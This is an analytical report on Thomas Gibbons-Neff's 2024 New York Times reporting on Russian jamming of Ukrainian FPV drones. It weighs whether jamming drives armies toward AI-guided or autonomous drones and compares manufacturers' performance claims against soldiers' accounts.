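# Thomas Gibbons-Neff's Ukraine reporting as evidence on AI and autonomy in combat

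## What Gibbons-Neff reported from Ukraine

Thomas Gibbons-Neff is an American journalist and former Marine infantryman who covered the war in Ukraine for The New York Times. He comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence in weapons mainly because of a March 2024 article, written with Yurii Shyvala, about Russian troops cutting the radio links of Ukrainian drones. A small drone that a pilot steers by radio is close to useless once the radio fails. AI guidance is one proposed solution, since a drone that can steer itself for part of the flight depends less on the link. The article covers only the radio failure and does not mention AI.

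Gibbons-Neff served in the 1st Battalion, 6th Marines from 2007 to 2011 and deployed twice to Afghanistan, according to War on the Rocks' *Thomas Gibbons-Neff*, an author page from his student days at Georgetown University. He reported for The Washington Post, joined The New York Times in 2017 to cover the Pentagon, and moved to Kabul in 2020. The Times made him bureau chief there in early 2022, according to Ahmed's *NY Times adds to Afghan bureau* (2022). By that April he was writing about Ukraine, and he later became the paper's Ukraine correspondent. By late 2025 he had moved to covering American gun culture. His time in the infantry gives some weight to his descriptions of trenches and mortars, but less to his descriptions of drone warfare, which took its present form more than a decade after he left the Marines.

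### Terms

A first-person view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers using a live video feed, often with explosives attached so that it can crash into its target. The pilot depends on one radio signal to send commands and another to receive video. Jamming drowns out a signal by broadcasting on the same frequency at higher power. It is part of electronic warfare, which includes any use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, as well as defence against this.

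Pilots can also get around a jammer without changing the frequency. A fiber-optic drone unspools a thin cable behind it that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming cannot block them. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that steers it through the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, even if the radio link has been lost.

International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. The US military has had its own definition since 2012. Under *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator once it has been switched on. A semiautonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator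 has selected.

So who picks the target matters much more than who flies the weapon. The department says a semiautonomous weapon may use terminal guidance, provided the operator decides which targets to attack. It also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semiautonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A drone can therefore lose its radio link, finish the attack alone and still be semiautonomous. The operator may choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but all tanks of a certain model don't count as a specific group. If a crew sends a drone to find and hit any tank in an area, the drone is autonomous.

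People outside the Pentagon more often describe weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it attacks a target, while one with a human on the loop can attack by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The directive still counts the second kind as autonomous, because it expressly covers weapons that can attack without an operator's input even if the operator can override them.

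These definitions may change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the order and calls for the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones themselves.

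### The March 2024 report

Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala's *Jamming* (2024), which the Times published on 12 March, opens with a drone pilot whose monitor blurs, then goes black. He swears and tears off his headset. Russian forces have jammed his drone outside Kreminna, a town in eastern Ukraine. The pilot, call sign DJ, works from an underground outpost a few miles behind the front.

DJ's small team belonged to the Bureviy Brigade, a national guard unit. Early that March it set up in the ruins of a farmhouse with antennas, frequency relays, a Starlink satellite connection and a laptop, and flew three missions with cheap Chinese-made quadcopters. On the first two, the drone flew toward Russian vehicles at upward of 60 miles an hour, carrying about three pounds of high explosive, but jamming cut the signal before it reached them. The third mission targeted a grenade launcher in a Russian trench.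 Its $500 drone lost its signal only a dozen or so yards away, less than half a second of flying at the speed of the earlier flights, and blew up in a tree above the trench. Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala called that mission "partially successful".

Jamming hit all three flights, but three flights are too few to estimate how often jamming occurred in the sector. They were also not a random sample, since they all came from the one team that the reporters described. Even in a random sample, three out of three would turn up about one time in twenty if jamming hit only 37 percent of flights. By comparison, a single drone company described elsewhere in the article flew 20 to 30 missions a day.

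The cause of each loss is also a little less certain than the loss itself. A pilot sees the picture blur and then disappear. CSIS lists terrain and distance alongside electronic warfare among the things that break a drone's link, and a drone dropping toward a trench may well have ground or trees between it and the pilot's antenna. Jamming probably explains most of what DJ saw, and he described it as a routine part of the job. But the article reports the soldiers' diagnosis, with no measurement of a Russian signal. It is much better evidence that drones carrying explosives were failing late in their flights, and that soldiers from several units described jamming as a serious problem.

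Both sides had used small drones since 2014, when Russian-backed separatists attacked in the east. In 2023, before this trouble began, Ukraine gained the upper hand by flying FPVs in large quantities. As artillery shells ran short that autumn and winter, Ukraine used FPVs to harass Russian trenches and vehicles and saved its shells for stopping ground attacks. Dyadya, a drone operator with the 63rd Mechanized Brigade, said his team worked at the same distance as a mortar but much more accurately. But FPVs could not fully replace artillery, which is useful partly because it is imprecise. A barrage blankets a wide area with fragments, which one or two drones can hardly do.

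By March 2024, Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala wrote, the bad days were starting to outweigh the good ones. Russia had more jamming equipment than Ukraine, and its troops had begun advancing in fog and rain, when drones fly badly. When one side switched frequencies or brought in a new jamming device, the other would catch up within weeks or months. Babay, a sergeant who led a drone platoon, called this "a constant arms race". Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military drones at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation in Virginia, also thought each side quickly picked up the other's FPV tactics.

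Russia had spread its jamming equipment unevenly along a front of more than 600 miles, and soldiers said that Russian armoured vehicles were often easy targets because they usually had no jammers. This is another reason not to generalise from Kreminna, because DJ's bad run could have been normal there while easy hits on unprotected vehicles were normal fifty miles away.

A good part of the interference came from Ukraine's own drones. FPV drones fly on analog frequencies, and store-bought ones come set to the same frequency, so a unit often needs a soldier who can write code to change it. With so many teams at the front, pilots sometimes lost contact with their own drone and saw the feed from someone else's. Dev, a drone technician, said this was the biggest problem after Russian jamming. He said the teams had filled the available spectrum and there were "no more frequency channels" to move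 to. Crowding also makes it harder to tell why a signal was lost, because interference from a friendly drone and enemy jamming can look much alike to the pilot.

Russia ran its drones from the top down. This made its fleet more predictable, with less variety in types and tactics, but it also let commanders coordinate flight paths with the jammers to block Ukrainian drones without jamming their own. In Ukraine, volunteers and people from the IT sector paid for and supplied much of the equipment, and each unit served as a kind of test lab for new technology. This produced a lot of invention but no command structure able to coordinate drone teams along the whole front. "There is nothing like that on the Ukrainian side," one operator said of the Russian coordination. The month before, President Volodymyr Zelensky had set up a new branch of the armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, partly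 to get FPV units working together.

The claim about Russian coordination rests on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and commanders and with military analysts. The article quotes no Russian soldiers. A Ukrainian crew can see that Russian drones keep flying while its own lose signal, but it has to infer what orders the Russians received. It cannot know whether Russian commanders were following a general plan or had made a local arrangement.

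Drones were also in short supply. Chef, who commanded a drone company in the east, said that almost all its drones came from volunteer donations. The government had sent a handful in July 2023 and some more in December. "We launch as many as we produce," he said, adding that "you can't just use FPVs to win this war." The last remark is one commander's opinion, given when he was short of drones and the army was short of shells, so it should not be read as a judgment about jamming alone. Ukrainian soldiers also had some reason to emphasize shortages to an American newspaper while Western aid was in doubt. That does not make Chef's account wrong, and other troops also told the reporters that they had to scrounge for drones.

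The article does not mention AI or autonomy. The FPV drones it describes have human pilots, and the remedies it discusses are new frequencies, new jamming devices, better coordination and more drones. Software comes up only because somebody has to alter it to change a frequency. Ukraine may still have had AI-guided drones in March 2024. Reporters at an outpost see only the equipment that the unit has and is willing to show, and an army testing a secret system would presumably keep it away from them.

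### His other articles, and his colleagues'

Gibbons-Neff's byline also appears on other articles about weapons in Ukraine. *Thomas Gibbons-Neff*, The Japan Times' index of his articles, includes one from April 2022 on land mines with timers scattered over a northeastern town, and one from July 2022 on Iran's plan to supply Russia with hundreds of drones. Later entries cover Ukrainian guns wearing out from firing thousands of shells a day (November 2022) and front-line snipers (October 2023). The article closest in subject to *Jamming*, from January 2023, is about a Ukrainian workshop trying to build a better grenade at a time when both armies had turned to dropping munitions from the air. In January 2024 he reported that Ukrainian troops in the east were outnumbered and short of ammunition, a shortage that FPV crews were trying to make up for two months later.

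Other reporters wrote the two New York Times reports that deal most directly with AI-guided drones. Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano wrote the one on "killer robots", which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *The age of killer robots* (2024). It opens with a test near Kyiv by the Ukrainian company Vyriy. The company's chief executive rode off on a motorcycle, and a drone that had locked onto him followed by camera, with no pilot steering. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, told the Times that efforts to automate FPV flights had begun in 2023 and run into trouble with the flight control software. A soldier in the 92nd Assault Brigade was among the first to use the new drones, in May 2024.

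Given those dates, AI may be missing from an article published that March simply because there was not yet much of it to see at the front. The soldier in the 92nd Brigade has the call sign Dev, as does the technician who complained to Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala about frequencies. They may be the same man, but call signs repeat and neither report connects them.

Mozur and Satariano's report also shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous." It describes Vyriy's drones that way, but a pilot still had to lock onto each target before the software took over. Under the Department of Defense definition, they are semiautonomous weapons with terminal guidance.

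C.J. Chivers, a writer-at-large for The New York Times Magazine who has reported on wars since the early 2000s, wrote the other report on AI-guided drones in the war, dated 31 December 2025. The Times's reporting on how such drones perform in combat comes from Chivers and from Mozur and Satariano, not from *Jamming*.

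## Does jamming push armies toward autonomous drones?

A jammer stops a drone by cutting its radio link, so it can't stop a drone that doesn't need one. This is the simplest argument that jamming leads to autonomy, and it gets stronger as jamming improves. Onboard guidance that worked perfectly could save at most one attack in ten if jamming defeats one drone in ten, but up to nine in ten if jamming defeats nine. Troops who had relied on jammers would have to shoot the autonomous drones down, put up nets or hide.

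Developers in Ukraine have seen jamming as a reason to make drones more autonomous. Fedir Martynov, who ran an innovation hub at the manufacturer TAF Drones, told Kirichenko for *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (2024) that AI guidance was meant to overcome Russian jamming entirely. According to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), both armies were looking to AI to counter jamming before either had large numbers of fiber-optic drones.

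But the same arithmetic applies to anything else that keeps a drone working under jamming. A better radio that saved nine attacks in ten would be worth as much as software that did the same. So jamming creates demand for a remedy, but whether that remedy is autonomy depends on how the alternatives compare, and partly on where in the flight the link fails.

### Why links fail near the target

A drone's receiver picks up the pilot's signal and the jammer's signal together, and what matters is roughly how strong one is compared with the other. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a transmitter twice as far away arrives a quarter as strong. If the pilot and the jammer have equal antennas and nothing stands in the way, then at the drone:

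jamming ÷ control signal = (jammer power ÷ pilot's transmitter power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the pilot has a 1-watt transmitter and the enemy has a 10-watt jammer beside the target. When the drone is equally far from both, the jamming is 10 times as strong as the control signal. When the pilot is 5 km away and the jammer is 500 m away, the jamming is 10 × 10², or 1,000, times as strong. When the pilot is still about 5 km away and the jammer is 50 m away, it is 100,000 times as strong.

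These values are assumptions. Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala's March 2024 report gives no transmitter powers or distances to a jammer. Terrain also matters, since ground that blocks the pilot's signal to a diving drone may not block the jammer's. Receiver design matters too. If the 10-watt jammer has to spread its power evenly over a band 100 times as wide as the drone's channel, and the receiver filters out everything outside that channel, the ratio at 500 m is 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1.

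The video signal travels the other way, from the drone to the pilot, so the jammer has to overpower it at the pilot's antenna. The jammer gets no closer to that antenna during the flight, but the video weakens as the drone flies away. With a 1-watt video transmitter and the same jammer, the ratio climbs to only about 10 to 1 by the time the drone arrives. Video still seems to be the weaker link in practice, despite this lower ratio. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, describes visiting a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, where control links were holding up well but video was still easy to jam. Analog video takes up a wide band at fairly high power, which makes it easy to find and jam. DJ's screen blurred and went black, which fits a lost video link at least as well as a lost control link.

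Either way, the last stretch is the worst, and it is the stretch that terminal guidance takes over.

### What terminal guidance does

The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. Software on the drone stores what that patch of the image looks like and searches for it in each new frame. If the patch drifts left of where it should be, the software turns the drone left. It keeps correcting until the drone hits, without further input from the pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies selling this function as an add-on module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that contains a chip and sometimes a camera.

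The pilot has to mark the target while the picture is still usable, so it matters how far away the software can lock on. CSIS put that distance at about 1 km on average in combat, up from 300 m in earlier versions. In the example above, jamming at 1 km is still 250 times as strong as the control signal, but the pilot no longer needs a link at 50 m, where jamming is 100,000 times as strong.

None of this helps the pilot find a target or reach it through jamming. Dmytro Lysenko, a pilot in Ukraine's 109th Territorial Defense Brigade, told Kirichenko that crews near Avdiivka sometimes flew more than 8 km around the battlefield to avoid Russian jammers. Terminal guidance would not have helped on the way, because the crews had no target in view to mark. A drone that loses its link that early has to navigate by itself, and if the target may have moved, it also has to choose one by itself. This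 is the most direct way jamming can lead to autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them, since a drone with only terminal guidance still attacks what a person chose. It applies only where a crew cannot stay connected until the target comes into view.

Automatic behaviour can also make a drone easier to beat. When they lose signal, some Russian drones turn back to the last place they had a good one. A Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, 2026) that his unit switches its jammer on and off to make these drones fly back and forth until they run out of fuel.

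### Better radios and better coordination

Russia badly weakened Ukraine's jamming in under a year by changing its drones' frequencies, without using AI in the drones. Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, described this in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*. In early 2024, jammers mounted on pickups were making Russian FPV drones drop in front of the vehicles. By spring, the drones had spread across 750 to 1,050 MHz, and the standard 900 MHz jamming module was no longer enough. Blocking them took four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn. Seven 50-watt modules drew more power than a pickup's generator could supply, and infantry could barely carry them.

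A radio can also change frequency many times during a flight, a technique called frequency hopping. Kirichenko notes that a jammer can beat this if its software predicts the pattern, but the technicians Schwennesen met said Russian jammers mostly broadcast noise across a wide band. The technicians' control radios ran software adapted from hobbyists' code, warned the pilot of jamming, switched channels automatically and had spare receivers. For video, they used unusual frequencies and relay transmitters. Schwennesen judged that jamming of the control link had not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones. However, the technicians' workshop served a strike unit under an elite directorate, and an ordinary brigade may well have had worse radios.

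Some of the interference that Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala heard about came from Ukrainian crews crowding each other's frequencies. Better coordination would reduce that interference and cost less than drones that steer themselves. A year later, The Kyiv Independent reported that both armies often jammed their own FPV drones because units in the same sector switched on jammers without telling each other. That report also casts some doubt on the good Russian coordination that Ukrainian soldiers described in 2024, although Russian coordination could have worsened in the meantime.

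### Fiber-optic drones

The fiber-optic drone is the best evidence that jamming doesn't lead directly to autonomy. According to The Kyiv Independent, Russian engineers looked at AI targeting and found it often less reliable than a capable pilot and more expensive to put on the drone. They tried a cable instead, as the American TOW anti-tank missile had done since the Cold War. The cable also carries clear video, and hills and buildings don't block its signal, so it would have helped DJ whether jamming or terrain cut his link.

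Russia first used these drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. Ukraine supplied its force there along a single road from Sumy to Sudzha, and Russian crews attacked the trucks on it. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) credits the drones with helping to make the Ukrainian position untenable by March 2025, and reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there. A force with only one supply road would have been in trouble anyway, so the drones could probably do less elsewhere than they did in Kursk, but their use then spread along the rest of the front.

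Ukraine was slow to follow. In March 2025 a prominent drone commander, Kyrylo Veres, estimated that about one Ukrainian drone unit in ten was using fiber effectively. State contracts delivered 374,000 fiber-optic drones that year, and deliveries in 2026 had passed 92 percent of that total by April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In January 2026 an official at a Ukrainian military analysis centre told Ukrainska Pravda that fiber-optic drones made up at most 15 percent of all drones along the front (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported that by September they made up 70 percent of the drones used by the National Guard, up from about a fifth. The two shares cover different forces, so they don't show how fast the whole army changed. Still, DJ's brigade belonged to the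 National Guard, and two and a half years after jamming spoiled his three missions, the Guard was flying mostly drones with human pilots and no radio link to jam.

Range also grew quickly. One Ukrainian team commander said in spring 2025 that most of his spools held 10 km of fiber. By January 2026, 15 to 25 km was typical and some crews were reaching 40 to 50 km, according to Ukrainska Pravda. In November a Chinese company was offering 100 km reels in Russia, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). That offer is weak evidence that small drones can carry 100 km of fiber and still do anything useful at that distance.

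The spool is the main drawback. It can weigh more than a kilogram, so the drone needs a bigger frame, motors and battery, and ends up slower, clumsier and easier to shoot down. The Opto 10, which came third in a July 2026 ranking of Ukrainian fiber-optic drones, carries 1 kg at a top speed of 80 km/h and costs about $2,000 with a thermal camera, according to Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* (2026). DJ's crew had been flying about 1.4 kg of explosive at nearly 100 km/h, and the drone on their third mission cost $500. The fiber can also snap or tangle, and it glints in sunlight, which can lead the enemy back to the launch site. (The Opto 10's maker is Vyriy, which also makes the AI-guided drones that Mozur and Satariano described, so at least one manufacturer was selling both answers to jamming.)

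Supply is another weakness. At 15 km each, Ukraine's 374,000 drones would have used about 5.6 million km of fiber. Russia's only fiber plant, at Saransk, made about 4 million km a year until Ukrainian strikes shut it in spring 2025. It was still shut in February 2026, leaving Russia wholly dependent on China, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports After Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). The Chinese price of a kilometre of standard fiber rose from 16 yuan to 40 in the year to January 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* (2026). That raises the cost of fiber for a 20 km flight from about $47 to $117, excluding the cost of winding it onto a spool. The increase is small for a $2,000 drone, but for an army that needs hundreds of thousands of them, the greater risk is that its supplier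 stops selling.

### Why both armies built AI guidance anyway

Interest in AI guidance grew after 2024, which suggests that fiber-optic cable had not fully solved the jamming problem or that armies had other reasons to want AI. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones that CSIS says were built that year. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the arrival of the fiber-optic drone to 2024 and the main push to integrate AI to 2025. It finds that armies used computer vision for terminal guidance especially where jamming disrupted communications, as one would expect if jamming pushes armies toward autonomy.

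Cable was also never an option for drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Russia's long-range Geran attack drones have relied on satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has now equipped them to compare the ground below with stored map images. Jamming is a very good explanation for that change, but a drone that navigates by itself to a building picked before launch does not select its own target. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia hit Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, but her account does not establish that they chose their own targets. She also reported that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, which would make them autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition.

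Armies also wanted AI for reasons that had little to do with jamming. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and officials told CSIS that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat. Pilots get tired and take a long time to train, whereas soldiers could learn the autonomous modes in half an hour to a day. Kirichenko reports that the head of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software for groups of drones, thinks people could hardly manage 10 to 20 drones at once without automation. On the Russian side, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relayed an industry source's claim that AI let one operator switch between several FPV drones and would cut training by one to two months. Companies and officials promoting a technology tend to exaggerate what it can do, but their claims are decent evidence of what their customers want.

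The timing doesn't separate these motives, because both countries were working on automated guidance in 2023, when jamming was already bringing down drones and trained pilots were already scarce. Jamming very likely made terminal guidance arrive sooner and spread further. The case is stronger still for navigation on long-range drones, which fly too far to use a cable. It is much weaker for weapons that choose their own targets, because a crew that can stay connected until it sees the target doesn't need such weapons to beat jamming, and by 2026 cable let many crews do that. This is an inference from Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala's reporting and later evidence. They reported that jamming was ruining attacks, but did not claim that it would lead to autonomous drones.

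## How well AI-guided drones perform compared with what is claimed

Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only about 10 to 15 percent of the time, far less often than one would guess from the videos of successful strikes that drone units and manufacturers publish. Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala described three missions by one crew, two of which hit nothing. Including those failures is their article's main contribution on performance, because calculating a success rate requires counting misses as well as hits.

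Three flights are far too few to estimate that rate, though. Counting the partial success, DJ's crew succeeded once in three flights. If the flights are independent, the 95 percent exact binomial interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. So the flights in the article can't serve as a baseline for judging whether AI guidance helps.

Drone makers and some Ukrainian officials say AI guidance already helps a lot. Mykhailo Fedorov, by 2025 Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told C.J. Chivers for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Sceptics think the claims go well beyond actual use, and they thought so before there was much AI guidance. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, complained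 that headlines made it sound as if the age of killer robots had arrived. Her article came out a week before Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala described pilots staring at black screens.

### The Fourth Law's claims

Some of the most specific claims come from The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023. Its TFL-1 module steers an FPV drone through roughly the last 500 metres of an attack. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises a report in the French newspaper Le Monde, gives the price as $50 to $100.

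The Fourth Law gave three different figures in 2025 for how much its module helps. In June, Azhnyuk wrote on LinkedIn that it made an ordinary FPV drone two to three times as effective, based on "what we see from the fields". The post, as quoted in dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases...*, gives no baseline success rate, number of flights or test conditions. In July, when the company announced new funding, the figure was two to five times, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). The announcement included a video of the modules in combat, according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. By September, when the company began mass production with the drone maker Vyriy, Azhnyuk put the figure at two to four times, according to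 Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*.

The top of the company's claimed range went from a threefold improvement in hit rate to fivefold to fourfold in three months. That looks more like a summary of customer reports than the result of a controlled test. A fivefold improvement is possible only for a crew that starts with a hit rate of 20 percent or less. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent of missions. Even a perfect module could only double the success rate of a pilot at 50 percent.

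CSIS published a similar claim, that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. It described this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is only right if the baseline is near 20 percent. An increase from 10 to 70 percent is sevenfold. CSIS is an outside observer, but it based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so its figures are not independent of what the manufacturers say.

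Soldiers have reported some hit counts for the TFL-1. In one front-line unit's trial, all of the first 10 launches hit, including launches against targets in "radio shadow", where terrain blocks the signal. The 412th Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots, call sign Jazz, told Le Monde that roughly half of his unit's first 20 strikes succeeded. Combat was almost certainly harder than the trial. If the module had worked equally well in both, the chance of all 10 misses falling in combat would have been only about 0.6 percent.

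Half may still be a very good result, but Velhan doesn't give the unit's earlier hit rate. If Jazz's unit would otherwise have hit 10 to 15 percent of the time, the module made it three to five times as successful, about what the company claims. If its pilots were already hitting 30 to 50 percent, the module raised their hit rate by two thirds at most and perhaps not at all. It is also unclear whether the 20 strikes include drones that crashed or lost their link before the pilot could lock on. Leaving those out would make the module look better than it is.

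A fair comparison wouldn't be hard to run. An army would need about 80 flights with the module and 80 without, assigned at random, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent. Chef's company flew 20 to 30 missions a day in early 2024, so it could have finished in about a week.

### Cost per hit

An army can have good reason to buy the module even if the claims for it are greatly exaggerated. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its success rate. The drone that DJ's crew lost in a tree cost $500. If we assume that such drones hit 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $2,500. A $50 module raises the price of the drone to $550. If it quadruples the success rate to 80 percent, a hit costs about $690. If it only doubles the rate to 40 percent, a hit costs $1,375.

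The module breaks even at a success rate of 22 percent, because $550 ÷ 0.22 gives the same $2,500. It adds a tenth to the drone's price, so it pays for itself once the success rate rises by more than a tenth, whatever the starting rate. If the module cost $100, the success rate would have to rise by a fifth, to 24 percent. Large orders are therefore weak evidence of a fourfold improvement, since an improvement of a quarter would also justify them.

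Ukraine also rewarded units for using guidance through its points scheme, in which units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that each confirmed kill with a guided drone earned an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias, or roughly $240 at the time. A crew that hit 20 percent of the time would earn an average of about $48 per flight from this bonus if every hit counted as a confirmed kill. That would nearly cover the price of a $50 guidance module even if the module did not improve accuracy.

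The calculation leaves out some costs. Fitting guidance can mean replacing a drone's analog camera with a digital one, according to CSIS. The night version of The Fourth Law's own drone, which has a thermal camera, costs 48,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,100), according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. A unit that switched to it from a $500 drone would have to more than double its success rate to pay less per hit, though much of the extra money presumably buys the ability to see at night. The calculation also leaves out the crew's safety. Crews are in danger for as long as they stay near the front, and doubling the success rate halves the number of flights they have to make for each hit.

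### The case against an AI revolution in 2025

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Several of its reasons came from manufacturers, who have little to gain by criticizing their own technology, so they are more persuasive than they would be from a rival or a campaigner.

The head of one Ukrainian drone company said in summer 2024 that guidance algorithms were too weak. He also said Russia was placing jammers along the front line, rather than just beside likely targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch. A second manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that it was still "raw". It normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones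 had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away.

Russia had similar problems. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. Both armies put their effort into fiber-optic drones instead. The institute added that Ukraine was short of money, computing power and people with AI experience, and thought the Kremlin's centralised control might hold back Russian developers.

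The institute's disagreement with the makers is partly about definitions. It did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person still had to pick out the target, which excludes nearly everything The Fourth Law sells. Its main conclusion could therefore be right even if terminal guidance was improving results for the crews that had it. But the institute also said that terminal guidance was unreliable on small drones, which directly challenges the makers' figures.

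The institute did report one system with more autonomy, a drone that reportedly detected and selected targets itself. According to a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six. The institute gave no success rate for them.

### Borysivka and the soldiers' view

Chivers visited front-line units, test ranges and manufacturers repeatedly over 18 months, and his report at the end of 2025 describes the best-documented AI-guided strike. A Russian drone team had apparently moved into warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot tried twice to hit the warehouses with ordinary FPV drones, but Russian jammers stopped both attempts. Another pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa locked onto a building and handed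 control to the drone. It lost its link on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any soldiers, but Lipa thought the Russian team would now move.

The strike is good evidence that guidance can complete an attack after the link is lost, but poor evidence of how often this happens. If one of the three attempts was bound to succeed and the type of drone made no difference, there would still have been a one-in-three chance that the Bumblebee was the one that succeeded. A building is also one of the easiest targets, since it is large and doesn't move.

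Moving vehicles are harder for pilots too. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres. Software on the drone doesn't have that delay. Chivers watched NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, test its Underdog module against a moving SUV. For half an hour, the drone closed in on the SUV each time the pilot locked on, whatever the driver did. This account comes from an observer rather than the manufacturer, but Chivers noted that the conditions were easy: daylight, slow speeds, no branches or power lines, and no other vehicles to confuse the software.

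But a captain in the Khartia Brigade, Lipa's unit, and other technicians who worked with AI-enhanced weapons told Chivers that these weapons tended to be brittle, limited and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. An engineer quoted by Velhan said that reliable guidance was "extremely difficult", especially when it had to recognise soldiers on foot.

This seems to contradict Azhnyuk's claim, but both could be right, depending on how often jamming cuts the link. As an invented example, suppose a skilled pilot hits 80 percent of the time if the link lasts to the end, and the software hits 60 percent of the time once it has locked on. Suppose also that the crew can always get close enough to lock on. If the link lasts in only a quarter of attacks, the pilot alone hits 20 percent of the time, and the software triples that. If it lasts in nine attacks out of ten, the pilot alone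 hits 72 percent of the time, more than the software. The two are equal when the link lasts in three attacks out of four. A multiplier therefore means little unless the maker also says how heavy the jamming was. Soldiers told Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala that Russian jamming was uneven along the front, so the same module could triple one brigade's hits and do nothing for another's. It would probably add least to a fiber-optic drone.

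### How widely armies use them

AI guidance was in daily combat use by the end of 2025. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules, according to Chivers. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of that year, according to a manufacturer's pamphlet, and pilots said there had been thousands more since. About 20 brigades had the TFL-1. None of these figures shows how many drones hit their targets. Chivers also found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

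In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most front-line drones would have guidance like his within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He was very likely wrong. Kryzhanivska reported in November 2026 that Ukraine had budgeted for 9 million drones that year. Not all of those are front-line drones, but equipping even half of them would take 4.5 million modules, 90 times what NORDA had delivered by the end of 2025. By September 2026 most of the National Guard's drones also used fiber-optic cable, which removes much of the reason to buy a module.

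The technology did improve. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) described the Kolibri, an FPV drone that uses The Fourth Law's guidance and can lock onto a target from up to 1,000 metres, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. NORDA said its module could already lock on from 2,000 metres by summer 2025. If those figures hold in combat, the May 2025 complaint that cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres is out of date. But the figures are makers' specifications, and they don't measure how often the drones hit their targets.

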